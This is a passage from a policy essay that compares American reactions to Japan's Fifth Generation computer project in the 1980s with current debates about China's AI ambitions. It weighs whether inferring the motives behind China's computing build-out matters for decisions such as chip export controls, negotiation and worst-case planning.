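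Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, thinks Feigenbaum manufactured the threat. American AI research had lost much of its military funding in the 1970s. When Japan announced the project at a conference in Tokyo in 1981, Feigenbaum praised it in his speech and called for more international collaboration. But when he returned, he toured American computer science departments to raise the alarm. Garvey points out that the project had no plans for commercial products.

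Garvey's account is plausible, but it also has the identification problem. Feigenbaum could have given the same lectures whether he sincerely feared Japan or wanted grants, and he may well have had both motives.

Officials in Washington were less certain than the book. The Intelligence Community Staff's memo reports that opinions at a White House committee meeting on 24 January 1983 "differed dramatically" and the members reached no consensus. Its author saw no strong commitment to a concentrated American response, and asked agencies how likely the Japanese were to succeed and on what evidence. The CIA wrote an assessment, but its 26 pages are missing from the released file. The memo also shows how easily Americans could treat separate Japanese projects as one threat. Japan had a different $200 million national programme for very fast conventional computers, and the committee asked agencies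 whether they needed a fast number cruncher or an AI machine.

Despite the doubts, a group of American companies responded by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), led by a former director of the National Security Agency. According to the Multinational Monitor (1984), MCC expected to spend $50 million to $100 million a year. The whole Japanese project averaged about $40 million a year, even at the later exchange rate.

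In October 1983, nine months after the inconclusive meeting, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* set out the programme of pilots' assistants and robotic vehicles, which would cost about $1 billion over ten years. Britain followed with the $500 million Alvey programme, and Europe with ESPRIT, at $1.5 billion over five years. By Garvey's figures, the three programmes together were worth six times the Japanese project.

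Fear of Japan was not the only reason for that money. DARPA justified its plan by citing "critical problems in defense", and the New York Times wrote in 1992 that the Pentagon acted only "in part" to meet the Japanese challenge (reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). A paper from the time, put online by the Nautilus Institute (2012), found almost unanimous agreement that America had to stay dominant in computing for national security. Many officials would therefore have wanted an American programme whatever Japan intended.

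The Japanese project closed in 1992 after missing many of its goals. The computer industry had moved in another direction, and the government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The project did train hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers.

Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged the project's economic impact to be close to zero so far. He thought the public had mistaken a vision for a set of final targets, and that people who had overreacted by talking of technological war were overreacting again by calling the project a failure. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, partly blamed the original plan, which was "broad and fuzzy" and generated a lot of hype.

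An analyst in 1983 who compared the texts with the money would probably have done better than Feigenbaum and McCorduck. The texts suggested a bid for world leadership, but the budget of tens of millions of dollars a year, the staged funding, and the lack of planned products all fitted long-range research better. Feigenbaum and McCorduck could reply that MITI had already helped Japanese companies overtake American ones in other industries, and that a small research budget might grow.

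The project's failure doesn't prove that MITI never wanted to dominate computing. According to charts in the American memo, the ministry and the industry wanted to be leaders in supercomputers, and in 1992 the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, spoke of having failed to achieve "grand goals". Garvey is right that the project was poorly suited to taking over the world economy, but that doesn't establish what everyone behind it hoped for. Historians can still disagree about the motive decades later, with the budget and results public, and analysts of the Six Networks have much less evidence to work with.

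### Ambitions that pass for achievements

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that Americans are making a similar mistake about China by confusing ambitions with achievements, resources with useful capabilities, and single examples with the whole picture. The ambitions usually come from central policy documents, which readers treat as descriptions of what China can already do.

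She criticizes what she calls the "but China" bundle, six beliefs that people use to argue against slowing AI development in the United States. Three are about inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three are about outcomes (commercial success, use of openly released models and adoption across the economy). She argues that American models have stayed ahead on general measures of ability, yet people keep finding new reasons to believe that China is about to win. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

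Electricity is her clearest example of a resource being mistaken for a capability. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power doesn't make up for missing chips. She also cites research showing that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. This is good evidence against a mass return to China, but weaker evidence about Chinese talent in general, since it leaves out everyone who trained in China and never left.

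Qian's argument concerns capabilities, so it doesn't show what Chinese leaders expect. A sincere ambition can still fail, so the industry ministry's computing target for 2030 could be a good guide to what planners want even if it predicts capacity poorly. The mistake she describes, thinking a plan has already succeeded, still affects estimates of motive. An analyst who makes it will overestimate how much the plan's backers have spent, and then look for an unusually strong motive to explain the spending.

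American speakers can also gain from the fear of China, as Feigenbaum did from the fear of Japan. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a 2018 Senate hearing on Facebook's misuse of data, where Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting American innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Such warnings may have contributed to the increase, but so may real advances in military AI.

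Garvey, who dismisses the Japanese threat, wrote in 2018 that the Chinese one "may have some substance behind it". By 2026 China had large data centres and strong models, whereas the Fifth Generation project produced prototypes that Japanese industry didn't want. The Japanese case shows the risk of inferring too much from plans, but it is no reason to assume that Chinese plans will fail too.

### Does the motive matter?

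A sceptic could accept all of this and still conclude that inferring motives is a waste of time and that analysts should count chips instead. A computing centre that a mayor built to win promotion can still train a model, and a rival government has to deal with that model whatever the mayor's motive was.

But counting chips shows what China could do today, while motives help predict what it will do next. If leaders had built the network as stimulus, an economic recovery would give them a reason to cut it. An offer of unlimited American chips would tempt them more if they expected AGI soon than if they wanted self-sufficiency. If AI models stopped improving, a government that expected AGI would lose its reason for paying for ever larger training runs, but one that mainly wanted AI in factories could carry on because existing models would still be useful there.

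The motive also affects what China might accept in a negotiation. Leaders who mostly wanted to spread AI through the economy could give up the largest training runs without losing much, as long as they could keep running models for hospitals and manufacturers. Leaders who thought AGI would decide the balance of power would ask for much more in return and have a stronger reason to cheat.

Mistakes about the motive can therefore lead to bad policy. According to Harvard's Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia, Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire argue that the usual American talk of an "AI race" has obscured what the two countries are contesting. They emphasise the spread of AI through the economy more than the most advanced models. If China's leaders see it the same way, restricting the best chips may slow Chinese laboratories without much harming Beijing's main project. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China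 AI Race*, Graylin warns that a strategy built on an incomplete understanding of the race could be far worse than the threat it addresses. He has spent decades helping American companies do business in China, so he knows the country but may be biased towards cooperation.

The sceptic is still right about emergencies, because leaders can change their minds much faster than they can build data centres. If China's leaders became convinced next spring that AGI was two years away, they could requisition chips that cities and companies had bought for other reasons. Even if only a tenth of China's AI computing capacity were suitable, that tenth would equal about 220,000 H100s, more than the estimated capacity of the large VNET site in Inner Mongolia. A military planner preparing for the worst case should therefore count the chips that could be requisitioned.

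However, the original motive affects how useful the chips would be. Scattered or weak chips would add little to a large training run. A network designed for many customers would take time to convert, and the planner needs to estimate that delay too.

The motive also doesn't matter when every plausible motive leads to the same decision. American laboratories should protect their models from theft whether Beijing wants AGI or better factory software. In 1983, Americans who thought their country had to dominate computing in any case didn't need to know why Japan was building its machines.

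The two analysts' disagreement is worth pursuing only if resolving it could change a decision. Suppose an official would pay for an expensive precaution if there were at least a 5 percent chance that AGI expectations had increased spending on the network. A's original estimate of 6 percent and B's of 42 percent are both above that threshold, so the official would not need to settle the disagreement. If the threshold were 30 percent, A would advise against the precaution and B would advise in favour. B would change his advice if he were persuaded to lower his ratio for the official texts from 3 to 1.5.
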